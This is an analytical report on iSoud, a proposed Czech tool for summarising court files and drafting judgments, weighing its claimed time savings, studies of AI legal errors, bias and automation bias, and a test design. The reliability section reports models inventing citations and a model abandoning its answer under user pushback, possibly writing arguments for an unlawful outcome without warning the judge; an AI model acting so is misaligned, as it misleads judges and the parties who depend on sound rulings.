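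Krištofík concludes that support systems need not breach fair-trial guarantees if judges evaluate them critically and justify their use openly. Improper reliance could weaken those guarantees, so he calls for stricter conditions on using such systems in court. This conditional acceptance puts him nearer to Horáček than to Paar on the main question. Úlehlová, writing on Czech civil proceedings, likewise proposes regulatory and ethical safeguards while keeping human decision-making as a cornerstone of a fair trial.

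Krištofík's example, COMPAS, gives the judge a number before the decision, while iSoud would supply arguments after the judge has named an outcome. Despite this difference, his condition of openness applies to both. Brejlová mentions no plan to tell the parties that a judge had used iSoud, and without knowing this they could hardly challenge how the judge used it.

Jana Odehnalová turns to natural law, the idea that some principles of justice bind lawmakers and judges regardless of statute. Her article, whose title translates as "Natural-law limits on the use of AI in judicial decision-making", appeared in May 2026 in *Soudce*, the magazine of the Czech Union of Judges. It discusses AI in judicial decisions generally, not iSoud. The Czech word translated as "limits", *mantinely*, also means the boards around an ice-hockey rink, which suggests a space within which courts may use AI rather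 than a ban.

Parliament could not remove limits based on natural law by amending the Code of Civil Procedure to allow automated rulings, because those limits would hold independently of statute. A common objection is that lawyers disagree about what natural law requires. A general principle of human judgment also may not settle whether a model can draft three paragraphs on limitation periods. The magazine publishes articles as their authors' own opinions, so the union has not taken a position by printing this one.

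### What still divides them

All of these people could probably accept the June panel's statement, but they would disagree about what it requires, starting with whether writing reasons is part of deciding. If a judge has fully decided and the reasons only report the decision, a model can draft them as an assistant would. But judges sometimes discover while writing that an argument does not hold, and change the outcome. If that happens often, a tool that can produce a fluent argument for either result removes a check on the decision.

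Another question is how thoroughly a judge must check iSoud's text to be in control of it. A judge could read the text for plausibility, or could compare it with every filing and open every ruling it cites. The panel's demand for thorough checking suggests the second, which would save less of the time Horáček hopes to gain.

They also differ on what to compare iSoud with and who bears the burden of proof. Any citation iSoud invents is a new harm if the alternative is a careful judge working alone, but iSoud may reduce the harm if the alternative is a judge who secretly uses a public chatbot. Horáček's case for moving soon is stronger with the second comparison, but nobody has published figures on how many Czech judges secretly use public chatbots. Habernal's position puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces the system, partly because mistakes in rulings are hard to reverse. Someone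 may discover an invented precedent long after the deadline to appeal has passed.

Published tests with low error rates should answer much of Habernal's criticism, because hallucination and the lack of evaluation are faults that developers can work on. Neither those tests nor a successful trial would persuade Paar that a machine can be a judge. If judges in a trial spent as long checking as they used to spend writing, that would weaken Horáček's argument but would not affect Paar's.

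It might be easier to agree on parts of iSoud than on the whole. Liga lidských práv, the League of Human Rights, recommends AI in the courts for anonymisation, transcribing hearings, organising documents, extracting text and administrative tasks. iSoud's text extraction fits that list and its summaries might, but its arguments for a chosen outcome do not. A court could start with the summaries, test them for omissions such as the borrower's limitation defence, and leave the argument function off until it had evidence on that too. Horáček would get a tool sooner and Habernal would get his evaluation, though much of the time Horáček expects to save may come from the argument function.

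## How much of judges' time it could save

Horáček's case for iSoud rests on the time it could save. The estimate is more than 229,000 hours a year, which is said to equal the annual capacity of one district court. Brejlová took both the figure and the comparison from the news site Česká justice and does not explain how they were calculated. The High Court's June press release on iSoudce gave no timings either. Without a published method, nobody can reproduce the estimate, but official figures on Czech judges and cases show what would have to be true for it to hold.

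### The estimate in judges and courts

A full-time employee with a 40-hour week, five weeks of leave and the usual public holidays works about 1,800 hours a year. Training and illness might bring that down to 1,700. This figure is an assumption, and many judges probably work longer. At 1,700 hours a year, 229,000 hours is the work of about 135 full-time judges.

Czechia had 3,031 judges in November 2026, according to Novinky's *Zrušíme 27 okresních soudů, oznámil Tejc* (2026). If they all shared the saving equally, each would gain 76 hours a year. That is about an hour and three quarters per working week, or 4.4% of their time. The saving per judge is modest and quite believable, even though the total is large.

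iSoud seems likely to start with civil cases. Fewer judges would then use it, so each would have to save more time to reach the same total. CEPEJ (2025) counted 1,027 first-instance and 462 second-instance judges working on civil and commercial cases in 2024. Each of them would have to save 154 hours a year, about 9% of their working time.

The comparison with one district court doesn't hold if it refers to judges. CEPEJ lists 86 first-instance courts and 1,898 first-instance judges, an average of 22 per court. (Another CEPEJ table gives 2,021 judges. The difference of 123 is exactly the number of first-instance administrative judges, who sit at the regional courts.) An average court has about 37,500 hours of judges' time a year, so the estimate equals the judges' time at six such courts.

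Even a large court's judges work far fewer than 229,000 hours a year. The Municipal Court in Brno, which is a district-level court despite its name, had 70 judges on 1 May 2026, according to Městský soud v Brně (2026). Each of them would have to work 63 hours a week, with no weeks off, to reach that total.

The comparison does work if it counts all court staff. Czech courts employ 3.2 other staff for every judge, so a court with 32 judges would have roughly 135 people in total. This is a guess, but the comparison may have set hours saved by judges against hours worked by judges, clerks and administrators together.

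### Minutes per case

In 2024 Czech courts received 3.18 new contested civil and commercial cases per 100 inhabitants, according to CEPEJ, or about 347,000 in total. About 61,000 more reached the second instance. If iSoud helped with every one of them, it would have to save 34 minutes per case to meet the estimate.

iSoud would not help with every case. A claimant may withdraw the claim, or a defendant may never reply and lose by default, which leaves little to summarise or argue. If judges used iSoud in 200,000 cases, about half of the total, it would have to save 69 minutes in each.

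The 1,027 civil judges at first instance have about 1.75 million working hours between them, or five hours per new dispute. The true average is probably lower, because they also have other work. Those five hours cover reading the file, holding the hearing, weighing the evidence and writing the judgment, and iSoud can't shorten witness testimony. Saving 69 minutes would cut the total by almost a quarter, or the time spent outside hearings by almost half if hearings take up half the total. But cases that need full reasons take longer than average, so 69 minutes would be a smaller share of their time, and a saving of this size may be possible.

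A proper estimate would use this sum:

*hours saved per year = number of cases × (minutes saved on reading and writing − minutes spent uploading, checking and correcting) ÷ 60*

Suppose that judges use iSoud in 200,000 cases a year, that it saves 90 minutes of reading and writing in each, and that uploading takes five minutes. All three numbers are invented. The result then depends on how long the judge spends checking and correcting the output:

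| Checking and correcting, per case | Net saving per case | Hours saved per year | Equivalent in full-time judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 70 minutes | 233,000 | 137 |
| 30 minutes | 55 minutes | 183,000 | 108 |
| 60 minutes | 25 minutes | 83,000 | 49 |
| 85 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 minutes | −15 minutes | −50,000 | −29 |

Every extra minute of checking reduces the saving by 3,300 hours a year, the work of about two judges. If checking takes 15 minutes, the remaining saving is close to Horáček's figure. An hour of checking would use up nearly two thirds of the time saved.

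Fifteen minutes is not much time to compare a summary with the filings and open every cited ruling. A judge has to read the reply to notice that a summary has left out something like the borrower's limitation defence, and after that has little need for the summary. The summary can still speed up the reading by showing the judge what to look for. But summaries would save the most time for the judges the June panel warned about, who don't check them for omissions.

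By contrast, judges already know the case when they get the argument material, so they can spot a wrong date or a misplaced burden of proof fairly quickly. Citations still take time to verify, so links to the cited decisions could save more time than a better-written draft.

How much of judges' time iSoud could save also depends on who does the work today. Where an assistant already summarises the file and prepares a draft, the saving is still useful, but most of it goes to the assistant rather than the judge. If an assistant takes over the uploading, that saves the judge time but doesn't change the total time the court spends.

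Errors that get through checking also take up judges' time in later proceedings. If 1% of those 200,000 cases had to be decided again because of a fault in the material, and each took ten more hours, judges would spend an extra 20,000 hours on them.

### Timings from other countries

German courts have built two of the best-known comparable tools, both for mass litigation. OLGA, at the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, sorts appeals in the thousands of claims over diesel emissions and picks out the details that distinguish them. IBM, which developed it with the court, has advertised that it cuts processing time by more than half. That figure comes from the supplier, and diesel claims are unusually well suited to such a tool because the same law firms repeatedly file nearly identical documents.

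Frauke, the tool at the local court in Frankfurt, is closer to iSoud. It handles passengers' claims against airlines, extracts facts such as the length of the delay, and assembles passages for the judgment once the judge has decided. Judges have already written these passages, so the tool has less room to invent a ruling and the judge has less to check. A Czech judge who hears disputes over loans, boundaries and botched renovations would not have such a stock of ready-made text. The time saved per case in Frankfurt would therefore not carry over directly to iSoud.

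The district court in Rotterdam has tried AI for a narrower task, helping to write the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence. The judges decide the sentence first, as they would decide the outcome with iSoud. Timings from a trial like that would be more useful to the Czech courts than timings from a sorting tool, provided they included time spent on corrections.

Controlled experiments with people other than judges give a better idea of the size of the effect. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave about sixty American law students legal tasks, such as drafting a complaint and a contract, and let them use the language model GPT-4 on a random selection of the tasks. The model reduced the time taken by roughly a tenth to a third, depending on the task, while quality improved only slightly and unevenly. Models have become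 far better since then, so the savings on drafting could well be larger now. Unlike judges, however, the students did not have to hear witnesses, and their mistakes could not cost anyone money.

People are also bad at estimating how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. They believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are long outdated, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the programmers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason not to rely on a survey of judges, and the High Court would need to record how long their work takes.

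### Where the delay comes from

Saving judges' time would shorten proceedings only if a lack of it makes them long, and Czech proceedings are not long by European standards. CEPEJ puts the "disposition time" of contested civil and commercial cases at first instance at 126 days in 2024, against an EU median of 245 days. At second instance, the figures are 80 days and 199 days. The Czech Republic ranked second in Europe for speed at first instance and third for all instances combined, according to Nejvyšší soud ČR's *According to the EU Justice Scoreboard 2026 the Czech Republic Performs Exceptionally* (2026).

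Disposition time, however, is an estimate based on the ratio of pending to resolved cases (European Commission, *EU Justice Scoreboard*, 2026). It isn't measured by following individual disputes from claim to judgment. A court that resolves a thousand claims over unpaid bills in a few weeks and leaves ten construction disputes for years will have an excellent figure, even though it doesn't reflect how long the people in those ten disputes wait.

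Lawyers complain about such differences. The attorney Jan Karabeleš says in legalweb's *Nejde o počet soudů, ale o srovnání rozdílů mezi nimi* that the same kind of dispute can take a few months at one court and years at another. Lukáš Dořičák, whom legalweb also interviewed, blames uneven workloads and outdated IT, including the lack of an electronic case file. He wants courts to use AI for tasks such as searching case law and analysing documents, but he doesn't single out writing judgments as the bottleneck.

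The court spends much of the time between claim and judgment waiting for the defendant's reply, a free hearing date or an expert. In the loan case, a handwriting expert might need two months, while saving the judge an hour on the written reasons would shorten the case by only an hour.

Capacity still matters, because the wait for a hearing depends on how many other cases the judge has. About 120,000 contested civil and commercial cases were pending at first instance at the end of 2024. If iSoud let judges resolve 5% more cases a year, they would resolve about 17,000 more, one seventh of the backlog. The parties would notice that, but judges could not then spend the same hours on the better decisions Horáček wants.

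The appellate courts may have the more pressing need. In 2024 they received about a quarter more civil appeals relative to population than in 2023, and they resolved only 94 for every 100 they received. Their disposition time rose from 64 to 80 days, which is still fast, and a single year does not establish a trend. First-instance courts, however, kept pace with their new cases. This difference is a reason to measure iSoud's time savings on appeals separately, especially as a model can probably summarise a structured ruling and a list of objections more easily than two contradictory filings.

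### The reform of the district courts

The ministry is also tackling uneven workloads by merging courts. After meeting the court presidents on 19 November 2026, it announced that 27 district courts would merge into larger ones, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Skončit má 27 okresních soudů* (2026). Most of the affected towns will keep a branch. Strakonice, Prachatice and Pelhřimov will lose their courts altogether, according to Domácí Politika's *Strakonice s Prachaticemi a Pelhřimovem ztratí soud úplně* (2026). The first stage, in Prague, Brno and Plzeň, is now due in January 2028, and the regions are to follow a year later.

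In a small court, judges have to cover for absent colleagues in other fields, so a criminal judge may have to decide about the care of a child. A larger court can let judges specialise and move them to wherever cases pile up. iSoud can't do either, and if it saves every judge the same share of time, an overloaded court will stay overloaded compared with its neighbours.

Tejc also wants to reduce the number of judges by up to a hundred in the years after the reorganisation, according to Novinky. A hundred judges work about 170,000 hours a year, three quarters of the time iSoud is supposed to save. Neither Tejc nor Horáček has publicly linked the two plans, and merged courts may need fewer judges regardless of AI. But if both plans went ahead as announced, most of the saved time could go to covering the missing judges' work, leaving little for looking up case law.

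Like the estimate for iSoud, the reform lacks published calculations. Respekt's *Soudcovská unie zkritizovala Tejcův plán na slučování jako uspěchaný* (2026) reported that the Union of Judges called it rushed. The union doesn't oppose merging courts in principle, but one of its leaders, Dalibor Zecha, said that the minister had promised judges supporting analyses and that none were available. Tejc replied that the ministry had been discussing the plan with the presidents of the regional courts since the start of the year, and that a court with 10 or 13 judges does not need its own management. He expects the reform to save more than 100 million crowns a year.

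Court mergers take up judges' and clerks' time before they save any. Dořičák points to Slovakia as a warning that an ill-considered reorganisation can lead judges to leave and proceedings to take longer. In the Czech Republic, the first stage is also meant to test how to combine the courts' databases, and one known problem is that different courts use the same file numbers for unrelated things.

If judges in Prague started using iSoud shortly before their courts merged, nobody could tell whether the software or the merger had changed the speed of proceedings. The High Court could avoid this by measuring how long judges take with iSoud during 2027, or at courts that will not merge. It could assign comparable files at random to judges with and without the tool, and count every minute from the upload to the signed ruling. With a few hundred files, it could replace the first line of the table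 above with a measured one.

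## How reliable AI-drafted legal reasoning is

The time a judge needs to check iSoud's material depends on what mistakes it contains and how easy they are to spot. Five kinds of error matter most in a ruling, and all of them could occur in the loan case.

Invented rulings are the easiest errors to catch, because looking up a file number takes only a minute. A judge can find all of them by checking every citation, but will notice hardly any without checking.

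That quick check doesn't catch a real ruling that the model misdescribes. iSoud might cite a real decision for the rule that the borrower must prove forgery, when the court had put the burden on the lender. The judge would notice only by reading the right passage of the decision or already knowing it. The legal scholar Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving AI errors, records fabricated and misrepresented material separately. His entry for one Maryland case from January 2026 lists two fabricated items and four misrepresented ones. All four were exhibits or submissions, so a model can misrepresent the case's own documents as well as the case law.

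Omissions, such as a missing limitation defence, are harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. The borrower may well notice the omission when the ruling arrives, but correcting it then requires an appeal.

Whether a judge catches the model's legal errors depends largely on how well the judge knows the field. Most civil judges would immediately notice that a four-year limitation period for a private loan is wrong, but they could miss a subtler mistake. For example, a model might correctly quote the rule that an acknowledgement of debt must state both the amount and the reason for the debt, then accept a note that gives only the amount. A criminal judge covering for a civil colleague at a small court would be more likely to miss this.

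Nobody can detect unequal treatment by reading a single file. iSoud might set out the same defence fully for a borrower with a better lawyer and in half a sentence for another borrower, and each summary could look reasonable by itself. Finding the difference requires comparing many files, or running the same file twice with one detail changed.

### Invented citations in Czech proceedings

Most of the known AI errors in Czech proceedings are invented or misdescribed sources, and a court can prove these errors by looking up the sources. CENDAI's public register covers false citations of both legal literature and case law. Brejlová does not say how many decisions it contains.

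On 1 December 2025, the Constitutional Court fined a lawyer 25,000 crowns, a quarter of the maximum, according to epravo.cz. In a constitutional complaint, the lawyer had cited decisions of that court and the European Court of Human Rights that did not exist, and grossly misrepresented others. The court suspected AI use because of anglicisms, incomplete sentences, inconsistent citation formats and confusion between two types of its own decisions. It did not object to lawyers using AI, but held them fully responsible for what they file.

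The court became suspicious mostly because of faults in style. A better model would write cleaner Czech but could still misstate a ruling, so judges can't rely on bad prose to spot such errors.

In the case where the Supreme Administrative Court refused to award costs, some of the cited rulings did not exist and others did not contain the quoted passages. The court had to check them all. The lawyer's statements should have helped the court, but they made the case longer.

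The Liberec case began when a driver exceeded the speed limit by 16 kilometres an hour. The authorities dropped the proceedings because of a procedural error, so he paid no fine. Pokorný reports that the driver still went to court over the official's invented citations and lost.

These mistakes don't give an error rate for iSoud, because they were made by lawyers and an official who may have used quite different tools. Nobody knows how many other filings lawyers wrote with AI without any false citation, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The worldwide total, which had passed 1,300 cases by April 2026 according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, doesn't give an error rate either. It can grow because models get worse, because more people use them, or because courts have started looking for false citations.

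Judges have made the same mistake elsewhere. In July 2026 India's Supreme Court annulled a lower court's ruling that relied on six invented precedents, holding that a decision based on fake material is no decision at all, according to *Зраджена довіра* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес. Both the opponent and the judge can catch a lawyer's invented precedent before the ruling, but when one first appears in the judge's own reasons, the parties can only catch it afterwards.

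### Three models sit a Polish judges' exam

The published test of AI legal reasoning that is closest to iSoud's work comes from Poland, which, like the Czech Republic, has a civil-law system. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Its candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a case described to them.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the much smaller Polish model Bielik in the 2025 exam, after the human candidates had finished. The models had the same time limits as the candidates but, unlike them, could search a collection of rulings and legal commentary. The researchers submitted the models' first output without corrections. The official examiners marked the judgments, as did another model, GPT-4o, using the marking criteria and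 the correct legal analysis that the researchers gave it.

| Model | Examiners' total (of 100) | Examiners' mark for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 0 | 88 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 90 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 0 | 85 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, and a single fundamental error was enough to fail a candidate. All three judgments contained several such errors. The models cited provisions that do not exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. GPT-4.1 also invented a legal problem that was not in the case and supported it with unrelated rulings. Yet its judgment looked professional and at first seemed sound even to the examiners.

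Claude's result is the most relevant to iSoud. The examiners considered Claude's outcome largely correct but its reasoning badly flawed. In iSoud, the model supplies the reasoning for an outcome the judge has chosen, so a judge who chose the right outcome could still get badly flawed reasoning.

The models did far better at finding facts. In 101 cases, GPT-4.1 identified the date of the appeal every time and the date from which the deadline ran 97% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the appellant had sent the other side a copy, it was right in 98.6% of answers on average. It was weakest at recognising when the parties had already settled or withdrawn the dispute. This supports using such tools for summaries more than for legal argument. However, a 3% error rate on the starting date is high when the outcome depends on a deadline. The models also worked from written case descriptions,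 which are tidier than a court file.

The marks for the judgments are limited evidence of how the models compare. Each model wrote one judgment on one case, so a different case could have changed the ranking. The examiners' comments, as Karp and colleagues report them, also seem to conflict. The examiners faulted Claude for naming a single adjudicator where the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several where it needed one. But the zeros for legal provisions are hard to attribute to chance, since three different models got them.

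### When like cases get different answers

Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, looked for unequal treatment under Czech family law. They asked GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 how the parents in an invented but realistic divorce case should share the care of their children. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The researchers gave one parent a problem, such as heavy drinking, debt or violence, and repeated each combination 20 times. The models produced 2,494 usable answers out of 2,880.

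All four gave Eve more time on average than Adam when she was the parent with the problem. The gap was about three or four percentage points for GPT-5 nano and Llama, almost eight for Gemini and more than 17 for Claude Haiku. Claude's largest differences were in these four situations:

| What the parent did | Adam's share | Eve's share | Parent1's share | Parent2's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly hurt the children | 8% | 67% | 3% | 3% |
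| Repeatedly hurt the other parent | 27% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Controlled the children's contacts | 35% | 60% | 37% | 38% |
| Moved the children to Prague without consent | 29% | 70% | 34% | 65% |

Claude Haiku's answers give a mother who beats her children two thirds of the parenting time, but Claude may sometimes have given the ratio the wrong way round. Eve's shares for violence against the other parent and for control are close to what the *other* parent gets in the neutral version. This is hard to check because the researchers mostly did not keep the full text of valid answers. In the last row, Parent2 also gets far more than Parent1, so names can't be the main cause there. Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, which may have affected the models' answers.

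Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and ran no significance tests. They also imitated a layperson asking a chatbot for advice, while a judge would give iSoud the whole file. Even so, changing one detail and keeping everything else the same is the right way to find this kind of error.

The skill of the parties' lawyers is another source of unequal treatment. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty configurations of various models then acted as judges, and in each trial they received one argument per side, written by different advocate models.

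The stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of trials on average, depending on the judging model. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and just over 90%. Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate would have won about half the time if the quality of advocacy made no difference.

Some of this is desirable, because a judge should respond to a better argument. The effect of order is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis presented the same two arguments in reverse order, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. The large commercial models changed least often, in 11% to 18% of trials. Part of that is ordinary randomness, since the same models also varied somewhat when they decided a case repeatedly without any arguments.

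These were hard appeals under common law, and iSoud doesn't choose the winner, so the percentages don't apply to it. But the order in which a judge uploads the claim and the reply should not change the summary, and a court can easily test whether it does.

A further experiment is closer to iSoud's final step. The models first decided a case by themselves and then received an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its longer-thinking mode, changed its answer in 11% of trials when it was given only the argument. When the conversation also included its earlier answer and the user argued against it, it changed its answer in 55%. GPT-5.1, in its medium-reasoning mode, changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was included. If a judge picks an outcome with no basis in law, a model that tends to yield to its user may write the argument for it without warning the judge.

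### What newer models may change

Newer models have since overtaken all those in the three studies. Harašta and colleagues mostly used models that were small and cheap even for the time. It would be unfair to predict from the Polish marks that iSoud will fail at legal provisions, and a model from late 2026 would very likely score well above 37.

It is impossible to work out from these studies how much more reliable later models will be. Invented provisions should become rarer, and the larger models were steadier in the experiment on advocates, which suggests that order will matter less too. Sensitivity to a parent's sex or a lawyer's skill may not fall as quickly, because a model can learn it from real rulings and filings. As serious errors become rarer, judges will get less practice at finding them, and the text containing them will read better.

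### What a case-law database fixes

The usual technical remedy for invented citations is retrieval. Before the model writes, the system searches a database of real decisions and adds the most relevant passages to the model's instructions. The model can then cite these passages, and the system can link each citation to the original decision.

Retrieval helped in Poland, but unevenly. On questions from earlier years, GPT-4.1 answered 78% correctly from memory and 88% with the researchers' most elaborate search system. On the real 2025 exam, the same system raised its score only from 72% to 74%. A simpler search of the statutes raised it to 78%, or to 84% when the query included the possible answers, which a judge wouldn't have. Claude did worse with the simpler search than from memory. All three models were using the elaborate system when they scored zero for legal provisions in the written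 judgment.

Karp and colleagues cite a study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from commercial American legal research tools with built-in retrieval, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant. These tools have since changed.

Retrieval mainly fixes the first of the five errors. It makes misdescriptions easier to catch, because the judge can follow a link to the passage, but it doesn't prevent them. Searching case law can't restore a limitation defence that the summary left out, because the defence is in the borrower's reply. Retrieval also doesn't ensure that the model applies the right ruling correctly or treats two borrowers alike.

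The search can also miss the decision that matters, as it probably would if iSoud relied on IDatabáze alone for the loan case. In 2025 Malý listed searching only free public sources as a limit of AI in Czech courts. That excludes the paid commentaries that many lawyers open first. If the database lacks a ruling that overturned an older one, the model will cite outdated law, and the link will still work.

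However iSoud handles retrieval, the court could add a simple program, with no language model, that looks up every file number in the courts' databases and compares every quotation with the original word for word. It would wrongly flag citations of unpublished decisions, but it would have caught most of the errors that annoyed the Supreme Administrative Court.

### A test on closed Czech cases

The court could measure iSoud's accuracy with a carefully designed blind comparison against human assistants on closed cases. The files should be complete, including hearing records and bad scans, because tidy summaries would make the task too easy. The cases should be recent and unpublished, so that the rulings can't have been in the model's training data.

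iSoud and the assistants would both argue for the outcome the court reached. The assistants would have their usual amount of time and would not see the ruling. Comparing iSoud with the assistants is essential because they also miss arguments and misread rulings. An error rate of 5% for iSoud would be alarming if assistants made errors in 1% of files, but good news if they made errors in 10%.

Before anyone reads either version, an experienced lawyer would list every argument the parties raised in the file and every provision that applies. Without this list, the graders would overlook omissions for the same reason judges do. The graders should be judges from other courts and see both versions in the same layout. After grading, they should guess which version the AI wrote, because the grading wasn't blind if they can usually tell.

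Two judges should grade each text separately, with a third to settle disagreements. When Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Judges are likely to agree more on specific questions, such as whether the summary mentions the limitation defence, than on a general mark for quality. A language model should not do the grading unless it first matches the judges on a sample, because GPT-4o marked the Polish judgments generously.

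The graders would count errors by severity, since a total that treats a typing error like a lost defence is useless:

| Severity | Meaning | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | Could change who wins | The summary omits the limitation defence |
| Serious | Could lead an appellate court to cancel the ruling, or misleads the parties about the law | The argument cites an invented ruling for a rule that is otherwise correct |
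| Minor | Needs correcting but affects nothing else | The summary gives the wrong date for the reply |

The number of files the test needs depends on what difference the court wants to detect. If assistants make a grave or serious error in 5% of files and iSoud in 10%, about 430 files would give the test a roughly four in five chance of showing that iSoud is worse. Detecting rarer errors takes more files. If iSoud made no grave error in 430 files, its true rate could still be as high as 0.7%. In 200,000 cases a year, that would be 1,400 files with an error that could change who wins.

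Testers would use a smaller set of files to check for unequal treatment. iSoud would process each file several times, with the parties' sex or nationality changed, the documents in a different order, or the same defence written better or worse. The graders would compare how fully each output presents each side. In a few further files, testers would request an outcome that the law clearly rules out, to see whether iSoud flags the problem.

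The court would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which can happen quickly. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to continue with its successor. Finding out whether judges catch the errors in practice would require the separate experiment with planted mistakes.

All this would take 2,150 hours, less than 1% of the 229,000 hours that Horáček expects iSoud to free every year. With 430 files, two versions of each and two graders per version, judges would make 1,720 assessments, which would take 1,290 hours at 45 minutes each. The lists of arguments would take the other 860 hours, at two hours per file.

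## Whether the decision remains the judge's own

A judge can sign a ruling and answer for it without having thought much about it. According to *Umělá inteligence a soudní přezkum* (Pomahač, 2026), Ivo Pospíšil of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court warned in November 2024 that judges should not let anyone take away their deliberation, the thrill of reaching their own decision or, in the end, their responsibility. iSoud clearly leaves the responsibility with the judge. Whether the judge also keeps the deliberation depends on how people behave once software has done part of the reading and writing.

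### How advice from software affects judgment

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. Judges are prone to anchoring even when no computer is involved. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study in which 167 American federal magistrate judges were asked, among other tasks, to set damages for a badly injured man. Some first had to rule on a hopeless motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000. They awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists further studies of anchoring and of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

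*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment. In the experiment, 150 laypeople from Spain judged three criminal cases with seven witness statements each. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt, correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

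A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used more clear-cut evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. The shift was small, but it occurred even though the right answer was obvious.

Judging first did not protect people for long, however. In the first experiment, those who had judged first were then shown the wrong rating and could confirm or change their own. Only 43% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the other group's 34%. Few people adopted the wrong rating outright. Most of those who got it wrong chose "medium", so the bad advice mainly made them doubt what they had seen. A civil judge who has to grant or dismiss a claim has no such middle option.

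These participants were laypeople with nothing at stake. Agudo and colleagues note that in real use, Catalan officials disagreed with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Yet fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated as high-risk reoffended. The officials' rare disagreement looks like automation bias, although they may have been right to agree with many of the system's other ratings.

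Assistance can also make people more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students to review Los Angeles debt cases in which the creditor sought a default judgment. Each student checked seven legal requirements in 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations they could open in the original file.

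The assisted students took 26% less time per requirement and were right more often. They were 88% accurate on the date of the last payment and the limitation period, compared with 78% for the unassisted students. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the creditor asked for more than the complaint allowed, while the unassisted students caught 11. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they noticed most of the AI's errors.

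The unaided court had not done well either. It had approved all 92 requests in one of the study's samples, although six had defects that should have blocked a judgment. Its attorneys had about four minutes per case.

This is good evidence for a tool that points to facts in a file, but weaker evidence for one that argues. A student can check a quoted payment date by opening the page, but no page will show whether the borrower in the loan case is lying about his signature. Worledge and colleagues also cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations that helped them check the evidence could reduce this. iSoud's argument material sounds closer to the free-form kind.

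Its summaries alone may not help much either. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 206 law students. Highlighting the important passages of a complaint cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, according to Worledge and colleagues. Summaries have probably improved since, but highlighting keeps judges reading the original text, and iSoud could offer it alongside the summary.

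*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with real judges, in which 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan were randomly divided into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those given the tool with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where errors are harder to catch.

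Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases, about 6% more at the median level of exposure, and parties appealed slightly less often. The judges' opinions contained more text that looked AI-generated, but Mehmood and colleagues found little sign of lower quality or of new bias by gender or religion.

This evidence doesn't show whether JudgeGPT changed who won. If a tool leads a judge to switch from one defensible result to the other, the number of appeals may stay the same, because somebody loses either way. To detect this influence, researchers would have to give the same case file to many judges and vary only the help they received. Nobody has published such an experiment on a tool that performs its steps in the same order as iSoud.

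### What the order of steps prevents

With iSoud, the judge chooses the outcome without first seeing a machine's verdict. Seeing the verdict first was the more harmful order in the Spanish experiments, so this is a strength of the design, provided that iSoud doesn't already offer arguments along with the summary.

But the judge still sees the summary first, and a summary can steer without a single error in it. Here are two possible openings for the loan case:

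- The defendant borrowed 200,000 crowns and has repaid nothing. The claimant has submitted a written acknowledgement of the debt from March 2024. The defendant raises a limitation defence and denies that the signature is his.
- The claimant sued four months after the ordinary limitation period had ended, and the defendant has raised this defence. The claim for 200,000 crowns can succeed only if she proves that he signed an acknowledgement of the debt, which he denies.

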